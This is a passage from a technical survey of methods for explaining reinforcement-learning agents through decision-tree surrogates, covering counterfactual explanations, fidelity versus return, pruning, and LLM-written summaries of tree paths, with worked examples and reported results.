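The method detects changes in movement, and Bewley and colleagues attribute them to the policy because the environment in their experiments is fixed. Outside a simulator, the environment often changes too. If a road ices over halfway through training, a car that brakes in the same places as before will slide further. The transitions change, and the algorithm may start a new period, even though the driver's policy is the same.

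An agent can also change its choices without the method finding a difference, if its movement stays the same. For example, a lander that changes its side throttle from 0.1 to 0.4 still moves the same way, because both settings leave the engine off.

Even in a fixed environment, a change in the agent's behavior in one region can look like a change in another. Once the maze agent can pass the lower wall, it spends more time in the upper part of the maze. Steps there make up a larger share of the log, which raises the divergence even if the agent's choices there haven't changed. Bewley and colleagues therefore also plot the probabilities of moving out of a region separately from the visits to it. This helps, but those probabilities can still shift if the agent enters the region at a different point.

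### Comparing the choices directly

An engineer can find changed choices by giving two versions of an agent the same states. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), Amitai and Amir let one agent act and record what the other would have done in each state. They then swap the roles, because the agent in control determines which states come up. The summary shows situations where the two would act differently.

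In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) turn such disagreements into rules. Their method looks for states where the old and new policies differ noticeably in both the most probable action and the most probable next state. The second condition leaves out choices with no real effect, such as the two throttle settings. A rule-based classifier then groups the remaining states by which action replaced which. In a simple navigation task, the rules describe three boxes where the new policy differs, for example by going north instead of east. The explanation also shows that the agent now collects more reward but spends less time in the user's preferred area.

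Yao and colleagues use Boolean rules, but a decision tree can serve a similar purpose. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) presents DeltaXplainer, which compares two classifiers by labelling each observation according to whether they agree. It then fits an ordinary decision tree to the labels and extracts rules for where they disagree. This could also work for two versions of a driver. If the old one brakes from position 2.5 and the new one from 2.3, a tree should separate out the positions between 2.3 and 2.5. With more than two actions, the labels would also need to record which action replaced which.

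These methods need more than the log that Bewley and colleagues use, because they query earlier versions of the agent, which someone must have saved. They also compare two versions rather than dividing a long history into periods, so an engineer has to choose which two.

The reward curve is an incomplete guide to which versions of an agent to compare. *What Changed?* (2021) notes that overall accuracy can hide important differences between two classifiers, and the same is true of reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) tracks logical rules for separate actions during training. In one task, the activation rate of the rules for loading rose considerably while the rates for movement stayed almost constant. The rates also revealed changes in policy after the reward curve had levelled off. Comparing versions from just before and after the last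 big rise in reward would miss these later changes.

### Is a contrast easier to read?

People may not find a contrastive tree easier to use, even if they explain events by contrast. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this with a simulated maze. Participants first memorised the simple policy of a player called Alice. They then predicted another agent's moves using either a complete tree or a contrastive one, whose leaves either gave an action or indicated that the agent did the same as Alice. Small trees had four or five leaves, and large ones nine or ten.

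| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significantly faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Neither |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | Neither |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and contrastive trees were not significantly better on any measure, even when they were half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have taken extra effort. They excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already read such trees fairly well.

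The study suggests that contrast doesn't always make an explanation easier, but it tests a different use of contrast from the one Bewley and colleagues have in mind. Its participants had to predict what one agent would do, whereas someone reading a training history wants to know how two stages differ. Narayanan and colleagues report that in a related task, choosing the better of two agents, Amitai and Amir's users did better with a summary of the agents' disagreements than with two separate summaries. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) also asks people to judge an agent before and after an update, though without trees. Bewley lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work for his tree models.

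## What explanations can be read from the tree?

Someone with a question about one moment doesn't need to read the whole tree. An engineer might ask why the car is accelerating now, what would make it brake, or why it braked a moment later. Bewley and Lawry answer each question with a sentence built from the limits of the tree's regions, using examples from a 200-leaf tree of the road environment.

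A factual explanation lists the limits of the region the car is in:

*The agent accelerates because position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and speed is between 0.021 and 0.045.*

Some of these limits may have nothing to do with the choice of action. Many of the tree's splits separate high values from low ones, because value had a weight of 0.6. If the car also accelerates in the region just below position 1.1, the lower limit of 1.1 doesn't help explain the acceleration.

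A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would lead to a different outcome, called the foil:

*The agent would brake if speed were at least 0.045.*

This is shorter, and it leaves out limits that don't affect the action. Bewley and Lawry also cite arguments that people find this form more natural and that it is more persuasive in law. The same method works for value, but the foil has to be a range because hardly any leaf predicts a particular number exactly. In one example, the value would be 0.3 or less if position were at least 2.64 and speed at least 0.024.

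### Fewest changes first

Many regions may predict braking, so the method has to choose one. It does this in four steps:

1. Find every leaf that predicts the foil.
2. In each of these leaves, find the state closest to the car's actual state. A feature that is already within the leaf's limits stays as it is, and any other feature moves to the nearest limit.
3. Keep only the states that change the fewest features.
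4. Among those, choose the one at the shortest distance, after dividing each change by the feature's range in the log.

Suppose the car is at position 1.2 with a speed of 0.03, and the log covers the full range of 3 for position and 0.2 for speed. Three braking leaves might offer these states:

| Closest braking state | Scaled change in position | Scaled change in speed | Features changed | Distance |
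|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1.2, speed 0.045 | 0 | 0.075 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Position 1.48, speed 0.03 | 0.093 | 0 | 1 | 0.093 |
| Position 1.32, speed 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.064 |

The third state is the closest, but step 3 removes it because it changes two features. The first state is closer than the second, so it gives the explanation, which is about speed.

Bewley and Lawry chose this order because ranking by distance alone tends to produce explanations that change many features slightly. Their rule keeps the explanation short and can also show an engineer whether changing a single feature would be enough. However, it always ranks one change, however large, ahead of two tiny ones. If the only single-feature option were to move the car halfway along the road, the method would still select it over the third state in the table.

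### Why the action changed between two steps

A temporal explanation compares two successive records. In the published example, the agent switches from accelerating to braking:

*The action changed because position reached 1.48.*

The numbers can only be an illustration, because the first record is in the region that ends at position 1.32, and a car that starts there with a speed below 0.045 cannot reach 1.48 in one step.

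The ordinary counterfactual search doesn't work for this question because the nearest braking state might be behind the car, and so irrelevant to a change that happened as the car moved forward. Using the second record as the foil would avoid this problem, but the explanation would then be that the action changed because the car reached the state where it changed.

Even a braking state between the two records can mislead. Suppose a car moves from position 1.38 to 1.47, and the tree predicts these actions along the way:

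| Position | Predicted action |
|---|---|
| 1.38 to 1.40 | Accelerate |
| 1.40 to 1.42 | Brake |
| 1.42 to 1.45 | Accelerate |
| 1.45 to 1.47 | Brake |

The right threshold for braking is 1.45, because the tree predicts braking everywhere from there to the second record. The nearest braking state is at 1.40, but "because position reached 1.40" is a wrong explanation, since a car at 1.43 has passed that point and still accelerates.

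With two features, Bewley and Lawry draw the smallest rectangle that contains both the proposed foil and the second record. They accept the foil only if every leaf that the rectangle touches predicts the new action. The tree then predicts the new action for any state between the two records that meets the stated conditions. Among the acceptable foils, they choose the one that needs the smallest change from the first record, again comparing the number of changed features before distance.

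Bewley and Lawry's published algorithm for finding this foil handles only two features, so it works for the road but not for LunarLander, which has eight. Checking one proposed box is simple in any number of dimensions because it only requires comparing limits, but the number of boxes to consider grows quickly with the number of dimensions. They suggest explaining each change of action in a longer episode and joining the sentences with "then" to make a story.

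### Charts of the road

On a flat chart of the road, the colour of each leaf's rectangle can show any quantity that the leaf stores. Bewley and Lawry draw separate charts of predicted action, value and movement. In the movement chart, an arrow in each rectangle shows the average change in state. On the road with penalties of 100 at both walls, the action chart has a Z-shaped boundary that keeps the car oscillating around the middle. The value chart shows high values where the car can keep oscillating this way and low values elsewhere.

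Another chart shows the density of the agent's visits, which is the number of records in a leaf divided by the leaf's area, with both features scaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, the region from 1.1 to 1.32 in position and from 0.021 to 0.045 in speed covers 0.073 × 0.12, or 0.0088, of the chart. If it held 50 of the 10,000 records, its density would be a little over half the average. On the road with two penalties, the visits cluster tightly in the middle. Very low density also shows where the other charts are unreliable, because the agent hardly ever went there.

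### Projection and slicing

A two-dimensional plot of LunarLander can show only two of its eight features. Projection averages over the other six, while slicing fixes each of them at a chosen value.

To make a projection, Bewley and Lawry divide the chart into rectangles along all the leaf limits for the two visible features. Several leaves usually overlap in each rectangle because they differ only in hidden features. The rectangle shows their weighted average. Each leaf's weight is its number of records times the fraction of its area on the chart that lies inside the rectangle.

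Suppose one leaf holds 300 records of a craft that is falling fast, with the main throttle at 0.8, and half of its area lies inside the rectangle. Another leaf holds 50 records of a slow craft, with the engine off at −1, and lies entirely inside. The weights are 150 and 50, and the average is

(150 × 0.8 + 50 × (−1)) / 200 = 0.35

The chart therefore shows a throttle setting that the agent uses in neither situation. The weights also rely on records being spread evenly within each leaf. If most of the 300 records lie in the half outside the rectangle, the first leaf gets too much weight.

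A slice at a fast rate of fall would show only the first leaf's 0.8. A slice gives the tree's exact prediction, but only for one combination of hidden values, which may never occur. For example, a user could fix both legs on the ground and then plot heights far above it. A user can also combine the two methods by limiting each hidden feature to a range and averaging within it.

Slices are useful for showing a counterfactual that changes one or two features, because they also show the regions around it. For example, if the braking region is very narrow, a slightly different speed would give a different action.

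### Simulated paths

The leaf-transition graph and the average movements can also answer questions about whole journeys, such as how the agent usually gets from one place to another. Bewley and Lawry first use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding cheapest routes, to find the most probable chain of leaves. They multiply the probabilities of the moves along each route:

| Route | First move | Second move | Probability of the route |
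|---|---|---|---|
| A to B to D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| A to C to D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The search chooses the route through C, even though the agent more often goes from A to B.

The second step turns the chain into a line by placing a point on the boundary of each leaf and connecting the points with straight segments. It then slides the points along the boundaries until the segments match the direction of the leaves' average movements as closely as possible. Bewley and Lawry report that the results are generally good, but that this step takes a lot of computation and can get stuck on a poor solution.

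The most probable route may still be very unlikely. If a chain has 20 moves with a probability of 0.5 each, the agent would follow all of them about once in a million attempts. The graph also doesn't record how the agent entered each leaf, so the path may combine parts of journeys that never occur together.

When the search finds no route, the log may simply be too short. If the agent makes a certain move at the end of 1% of its stays in a region, there is about a 90% chance that a log of ten stays does not include that move. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 stays.

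### The lander's lopsided approach

The LunarLander task is symmetric, so a good agent should land equally well from either side. The projections suggest that this agent doesn't. It gets higher value and takes a less curved route when it approaches from the left. Around a height of 1, the side engine tends to push left, which Bewley and Lawry think may explain the wider approaches from the right.

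They then simulated many paths between a starting area and a target area, and drew the more probable ones darker. The paths from the right were again wider, and some missed the landing zone. When that happened, the craft had to shuffle along the ground to reach it, which they describe as a major source of lost value. Another set of paths showed how the craft recovers from a tilt. It returned directly to upright from one side but tended to swing past upright from the other, a common sign of a badly tuned controller.

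The charts show that the agent handled the two sides differently, which its high average reward didn't reveal. But the projections and the paths come from the same 450-leaf tree, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

An engineer who can query the agent can test for symmetry more directly. The engineer takes a recorded state, reverses the signs of the horizontal position, horizontal velocity, angle and rotation, swaps the two leg contacts, and queries the agent on the result. If the agent is symmetric, the side throttle should reverse and the main throttle should stay the same.

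### True of the tree, false of the agent

The counterfactual about speed describes the tree, and the agent may not behave that way. Suppose the agent brakes above a speed of 0.05 at position 1.1, and this threshold falls steadily to 0.04 at position 1.32. The tree's single limit of 0.045 then matches the agent's threshold only in the middle of the region. At position 1.15 and a speed of 0.046, the tree predicts braking but the agent still accelerates.

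The search makes such errors more likely because it always selects a foil on the edge of a region, where a slightly misplaced boundary changes the answer. A tree that matches the agent in 95% of recorded states could be wrong much more often in the states that its counterfactuals describe.

The leaf's average can also be inaccurate for states near the leaf's boundary. In the example about value, the foil is a car at position 2.64 with a speed of 0.024. That car has 0.36 of road left and needs about 0.29 to stop, so it can still avoid the wall. The predicted value of 0.3 or less is an average that may also include faster cars and cars closer to the wall.

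"At least 0.045" is also too broad, because the braking leaf has an upper limit on speed that the sentence omits. On one version of the road, the agent accelerates again once it can't avoid the right wall, so a much faster car might not brake at all. The rectangle test for temporal explanations guards against such omissions, but the ordinary counterfactual search has no such test.

Finally, the edited state may be physically impossible. For example, the search could propose a state in which a lander high in the air has a leg touching the ground, because that edit changes only one feature. A realistic alternative would also lower the craft, but the search would reject it because it changes more features. The closest state in a foil leaf may also be unlike any of the leaf's records, since a leaf covers a box that usually has corners with no data.

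### Running the agent on the edited state

To check a counterfactual, we can give the agent the edited state and see what it does. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, build this check into a system in which a language model explains another model's decisions. They classify evidence from surrogates as potentially unfaithful, because the original model may not do what a surrogate predicts.

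In this method, the language model first drafts an explanation using several analysis tools. It then breaks the draft into separate claims and plans up to three tests for each doubtful one. If the draft claims that the agent made a tool because it wanted iron, a test might remove the iron and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the tool, that counts against the claim. The final explanation keeps the claims that pass, drops or rewrites those that fail, and omits or qualifies those that remain unclear.

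Kim and colleagues tested this on Crafter, a game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three agents with different preferences, such as finding diamonds or avoiding attacks on monsters, and wrote 41 scenarios, each with a question about one agent. To score an explanation, they used the language model a second time to draw five predictions from it about how the agent would act in edited states. They then ran the agent in those states, and the faithfulness score was the share of predictions that were correct. The language model also rated how informative each explanation was.

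| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of analysis tools | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Planned use of tools, no checks | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Planned use of tools, general self-review | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Planned use of tools, claims tested on the agent | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The self-review score comes from a separate round of scoring, in which the full method got 0.40, still more than twice as high. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft was therefore less effective than testing the claims. Explanations that predicted the agent very badly were rated almost as informative as the best ones.

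The real gain may be somewhat smaller than the difference in scores. Each explanation was tested with questions generated from it, and an explanation that reports the result of a simple edit can lead to an easy question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that test difficulty can vary in this way. They did not compare their method with one that gave the language model the same number of extra queries without targeting particular claims, and they did not test whether the explanations helped people. Even with the checks, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

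Kim and colleagues' results on three familiar datasets show how knowledge of a task can be mistaken for knowledge of a model. A language model with no tools scored 0.74, the highest of any method, where chance was 0.5. When they removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, that score fell to 0.68 according to their text, or 0.60 according to a table. The full method's score barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.71.

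Their system doesn't use decision trees, but the same check would work for TripleTree. For the car at position 1.2, an engineer could query the agent at speeds of 0.044 and 0.046. If it accelerates at the first and brakes at the second, the explanation is right at that position. If it brakes at both, the explanation is true but doesn't give the smallest change. Someone with only the log can't query the agent, but they can count how often it braked in recorded states just above the limit.

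Running the agent doesn't solve the problem of impossible states. A neural network returns an action for any list of numbers, including one that describes an agent high in the air with a leg on the ground. Kim and colleagues would count such tests as inconclusive, but someone must first specify which states are possible. A successful test also confirms only that this edit changes the action, not that the edited feature was the only cause.

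### Putting a path into words

A path through a large tree can contain dozens of tests, many of them trivial, so *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to summarise such paths. The method trains a tree to copy the agent, follows the current state from the top of the tree to a leaf, and turns each test on the way into a short sentence. The prompt contains these sentences, the agent's action, a description of the environment and some worked examples.

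The agents were a medic and an engineer searching a grid of 20 rooms for disaster victims. If the engineer's decision path consists mostly of tests for rubble, GPT-4 can infer that the engineer is looking for rubble to clear. If the path contains only tests of whether rooms have been explored, the engineer is more likely to be searching.

Language models can also invent facts and motives. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 explanations for false facts and wrong assumptions, and compared them with explanations GPT-4 wrote when it received five examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the tree path, or neither. The explanations based on tree paths contained significantly fewer of these errors than either alternative.

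In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) followed this with a larger test on seven groups of situations. The rate of invented content ranged from 0 to 15% with tree paths, averaging about 9%, and from 12% to 60% without any information about the agent's behaviour, averaging about 32%. Examples of behaviour could raise the rate. When the agents moved in a fixed pattern, it was 57% with examples and 30% without, apparently because GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had less information.

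The tree paths also corrected GPT-4's tendency to assume that agents would clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they found them. In ambiguous situations where the agents were exploring first, GPT-4 identified their strategy in 90% of cases when given a tree path and in none when given either alternative. It correctly identified where the agent was going in only 35% of the same cases. Each figure is based on 20 explanations.

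The agents in these accuracy tests followed hand-written strategies, according to a later version of the work, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). This allowed a fair check of GPT-4's inferences, because the agents' true aims were known. But a strategy like "explore every room, then clear rubble" is already close to a list of rules, and a neural network's policy may be much harder for a tree to capture.

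The method also explains an action only when the tree and the agent both choose it. Zhang and colleagues found that the trees matched 83% to 100% of actions in the rescue task, but only 78% in a version of Pacman and 75% in a navigation game. About a quarter of actions in the navigation game would therefore get no explanation, and these may include the unusual ones that a user most wants to understand. Even when the tree and the agent choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons.

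Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 2025 study that people cannot reliably detect content invented by the language model. The 29 participants marked statements they thought were false or illogical, and their marks had no significant relationship with the actual inventions. The study is too small to settle the question, because its margin of error includes both no ability to detect inventions and considerable ability. In the larger 2023 study, 40 participants also showed no significant preference between explanations with and without invented content.

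The 2023 systems let users ask follow-up questions, including what the agent would do if something were different. GPT-4 answered these from the existing path and conversation, without running the agent. In one exchange, a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in a particular room. GPT-4 replied that if there was a victim there, its absence from the path suggested the medic had not observed it or had not taken it into account. That doesn't follow, because a tree can omit a feature that the agent uses, for example when another feature nearly always changes with it. To find out whether a victim in that room affects what the medic does, a user would have to add or remove one and run the medic again.

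## What does the tree preserve, and what does it lose?

An explanation taken from a tree holds for the agent only where the two match, and they can match in one respect while differing in another. An engineer who wants to predict the agent's next action needs a tree that chooses the same actions. To replace the agent, the tree has to do the job as well, and to warn of crashes it needs accurate values. Four measures cover these uses:

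| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Action agreement | The share of states in which the tree and the agent choose the same action |
| Return retained | The average return with the tree in control, divided by the agent's average return |
| Value error | The root-mean-square difference between the tree's predicted values and the returns that followed |
| Movement error | The root-mean-square error in each feature's predicted change, divided by the standard deviation of that feature's changes and added over the features |

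Many papers call action agreement "fidelity". It only works for discrete actions, so for throttles and other continuous controls *ORCAID* uses the mean squared difference between the tree's and the agent's actions. Trees that only copy actions have no score on the last two measures.

The measures can disagree even within one leaf. For example, the two cars on the road with penalties of 100 brake at positions 2.75 and 2.85. A leaf that covers both and predicts "brake" always matches the agent and loses no return. But if it holds equal numbers of each, it predicts a value of about −45 for both, when the true values are about 0 and −90. Its value error is about 45, and it doesn't show which car will crash.

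High agreement can also mean very little. If an agent accelerates in 95% of states, a single-leaf tree that always accelerates scores 95%. The share of return retained can mislead when returns are negative or close to zero. In Pendulum, where no reward is above zero, Ringer and Tokic report an average return of −174 for the agent and −207 for its tree. Dividing the tree's return by the agent's gives 119%, although the tree did worse. Measuring both returns from a common baseline, such as the return of an agent that acts at random, is safer. If that baseline were −1,200, the tree would keep (−207 + 1,200) / (−174 + 1,200), or about 97%, of the agent's improvement over it.

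### Similar agreement, opposite returns

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) measured both agreement and return for agents that play two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and agents that fly LunarLander. They trained the agents with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. They then ran the trained agents for 1,000 episodes per environment, recorded every state with the agent's action, and fitted three kinds of surrogate to the full record: decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression calculates one weighted sum and rounds it to the number of an action.

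The table gives the return of each surrogate as a percentage of its agent's return:

| Environment and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
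| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

The A2C agents for the two Atari games are missing because each chose the same action every time. The MsPacman agent did so in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree has a single leaf and any surrogate can match the agent perfectly. Qian and colleagues point out that these agents therefore can't be used to tell which surrogate is better.

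Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the evidence for left and right is equally strong, the average is 2 and the surrogate fires the main engine, even though nothing in the data supports doing so.

The measures conflict most clearly for the LunarLander DQN agent. Its tree matched 78.0% of the agent's actions and kept 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression matched 73.0% and earned 198.4% of the agent's return. Qian and colleagues describe this agent as one of the weaker ones, so there was plenty of room to improve on it. The tree departed from the agent less often than logistic regression did, but its departures did more harm. Small errors can also compound once a surrogate is in control, and counting matching actions on the agent's own states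 does not measure this effect.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent, but for explaining the agent, agreement should be the main measure. A copy that earns twice the agent's return must fly quite differently, so it can't closely describe how the agent flies.

The published agreement and return scores are for the full trees, but the diagrams show only the top three levels, to keep them legible. A reader who follows a path through a diagram is therefore using a smaller model, and the scores don't apply to it.

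A tree copied from a power-grid agent agreed with its agent about as often as the lander's tree did, but had the opposite effect on return. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained an agent on a simulated grid with 14 substations, where it chooses among 219 ways of switching connections to keep lines from overloading. They copied it with a tree of 100 leaves and with a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees. They tested all three on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks each. The tree reached the end of 59 episodes and the agent reached the end of 37.

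| Surrogate | Actions matched | Return compared with the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Tree for the lander | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression for the lander | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| Tree for the grid | 78.3% | 123.3% |
| Forest for the grid | 63.3% | 123.2% |

The forest disagreed with the grid agent much more often than the tree did, yet earned almost the same reward. Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several reasons why both might beat the agent. The agent chooses partly at random and its training had not fully converged, so it sometimes picks a poor action where the copies don't. The copies' training data also contained only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, which focused their training on decisions that matter. Rerunning the agent with its most probable action taken every time could help separate these explanations. If its reward rose to the tree's level, the tree's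 advantage would have come from removing the randomness.

### Faithful to the agent or to the task

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches a model, not how well either one matches the world. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much the two can differ, using linear surrogates that copy neural networks trained to predict numbers. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but its R² for the actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. An ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78.

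In a test on Californian house prices, the surrogate's fidelity to the network did not indicate which of the two predicted prices more accurately. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of homes by income and also tested it on the bottom and top 10%. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and top groups. Its error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 lower in the top group, where the network did badly.

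These experiments all use regression, without actions, sequences of states or decision trees, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. They do show that a gap between fidelity and performance can appear even when errors don't compound. For an agent, the practical lesson is to decide what the tree should be faithful to. A tree that closely matches a reckless driver describes bad driving accurately, but it will mislead someone who reads it as advice on how to drive.

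### The cost of straight cuts

Some of the mismatch between the tree and the agent comes from the shape of the regions in which each chooses a given action. For example, an agent might brake whenever its speed is greater than its distance from the wall, with both scaled from 0 to 1. On a plot of the two features, the boundary between braking and accelerating is a diagonal line. An ordinary tree has to approximate that line with boxes, because each of its splits tests only one feature.

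One way is to cut the square into n vertical strips of equal width, then split each strip once, at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. The tree is wrong in two small triangles per strip, each with two sides of length 1/(2n) and an area of 1/(8n²). The n strips contain 2n triangles, so the total error is 1/(4n) of the square. The tree has two leaves per strip, or L = 2n leaves altogether, which gives

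error = 1/(2L)

If the agent's states are spread evenly over the square, reducing the error to 1% takes 50 leaves, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 500. A single slanted split would follow the diagonal exactly with two leaves.

More features make this worse. If the agent brakes when one feature exceeds the average of two others, the strips become columns. Reducing the error to 1% then takes 17 × 17 equal columns with two leaves each, or 578 leaves, even though the rule still fits in one short sentence.

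*ORCAID* tries to limit how much slanted splits reduce readability. It puts a linear formula in each leaf, so an action can vary smoothly within a region. It then drops features from the formulas when doing so barely raises the error, and merges neighbouring leaves into one rule. It also measures model size by the number of parameters, which is fairer than counting leaves when a single test can contain eight weights.

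### Pruning a large tree

Trees that match complicated agents closely tend to be too big to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees have about 1,801 leaves per agent at depth 15 and 4,201 at depth 20. One response is to grow a large tree and then prune it, checking at each stage what has been lost.

Ringer and Tokic begin with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Some of these are already much worse than the agents they copy, before any pruning:

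| Task | Agent's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees for two simulated walking and running robots, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, keep only 46% and 56% of the reward. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on the number of leaves causes this loss. The arithmetic for three features makes that plausible, because the robots' movements depend on many features at once.

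The LunarLander results are better than the 2023 preprint on oblique trees would suggest. In that preprint, no ordinary tree up to depth 10 solved the task. Ringer and Tokic limited the number of leaves instead of the depth, which allows a tree to go deep where detail is needed. The agents and the data also differed, so the leaf limit may not fully explain the better results.

Their pruning method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning, relies on the idea that the tree can usually do without the nodes it seldom visits. It works as follows:

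1. Run the tree in the environment and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree, and keep the change if the average reward stays above a minimum.
4. If the reward falls too far, restore the batch, divide it in half and try each half separately, down to single nodes if necessary.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action, then start again.

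The minimum acceptable reward changes as pruning proceeds. Suppose the original tree earns 200, and the user allows a loss of 5% per step and 20% overall. Each new tree may then earn up to 10 points less than the one before, but never less than 160. The method also caps the minimum at 190, so that a lucky score of 230 at one step doesn't raise the minimum to 220 for the next.

Merging leaves with the same action is harmless in a tree that only copies actions, but in a TripleTree it would undo many of the splits, putting the cars that brake at 2.75 and 2.85 back in one leaf.

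In most environments, reward holds up as the tree shrinks and then drops sharply. The series for continuous LunarLander is much less regular:

| Leaves | Average reward | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves scored higher than the tree with 126 and passed the 200 points that count as a solution. Removing one more leaf lowered the score by 38 points. The highest score in a long series of noisy ones is partly due to luck, so anyone who picks the 32-leaf tree for its score should test it again on new episodes.

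The averages also don't show how the trees fail. A tree that scored 250 in 77% of its episodes and crashed with a score of −100 in the rest would average about 170, with a standard deviation of about 147. The 31-leaf tree has similar figures, so it may fly well in most episodes but crash in nearly a quarter of them. A success rate would show this directly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the percentage of episodes in which the tree maintains balance for all 1,000 steps of a balancing task, alongside the average return and the error in the actions.

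Pruning sometimes improves a tree. In their 2020 traffic study, Bewley and colleagues used trees of different sizes to drive simulated vehicles, and trees of intermediate size had fewer collisions and traffic jams than the largest. They suggest that fewer leaves may mean fewer changes of acceleration and smoother driving. Ringer and Tokic suspect that their larger trees had fitted chance patterns.

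Neither study shows that a pruned tree is easy to understand. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but concede that a larger tree with clear features might be easier to follow than a smaller one with obscure features.

### Random choices

A tree loses an agent's randomness if each leaf stores only the most common action. Suppose an agent in a given situation goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. The tree always predicts left. No tree can match more than 60% of the recorded choices there, even with more leaves, because the situation is the same every time.

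The loss matters when an agent randomizes for a reason, as in games where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) fits trees to such strategies. It measures a tree's error by adding up the absolute differences between the tree's action probabilities and the strategy's. In the example, a leaf that always goes left has an error of |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8, and one that stores the probabilities 60% and 40% has an error of 0. The paper also measures how much expected value the tree loses. The final trees use only five of 156 features at each node, and they match the strategy less closely than trees that use all of them because they lose many small corrections.

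A tree that stores probabilities can match the agent less often on single cases but describe its overall behavior better. Suppose people change their minds in 10% of conversations. A model that always predicts "no change" is right 90% of the time but predicts that nobody ever changes their mind. A model that predicts a change at random in 10% of cases is right only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), yet gets the overall rate of change right. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports this problem in surrogates for a language model that plays people in a social simulation. Versions with slightly lower accuracy on single cases could reproduce the overall rate of change much better.

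### Memory

A tree that uses only the current state also loses anything the agent remembers. For example, a delivery robot that serves two rooms in turn reaches a junction with the same position and speed each time, but alternates between turning left and right. A tree based on position and speed can predict only half of the turns. Adding the direction of the last turn as a feature lets it predict every turn.

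That remedy works if the observer correctly guesses what the agent remembers. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) instead searches for the memory, by representing an agent as a short program with internal states and looking for programs that would explain its observed actions. A program can store the last turn and update it at the junction, whereas an ordinary tree retains nothing from one step to the next.

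### Rare states

Rare states have little effect on any average. If a log of 10,000 records contains 20 in which a fast car is close to the wall, a tree that gets all 20 wrong can still match 99.8% of the agent's actions. But a car driven by that tree might crash every time it reaches one of these states.

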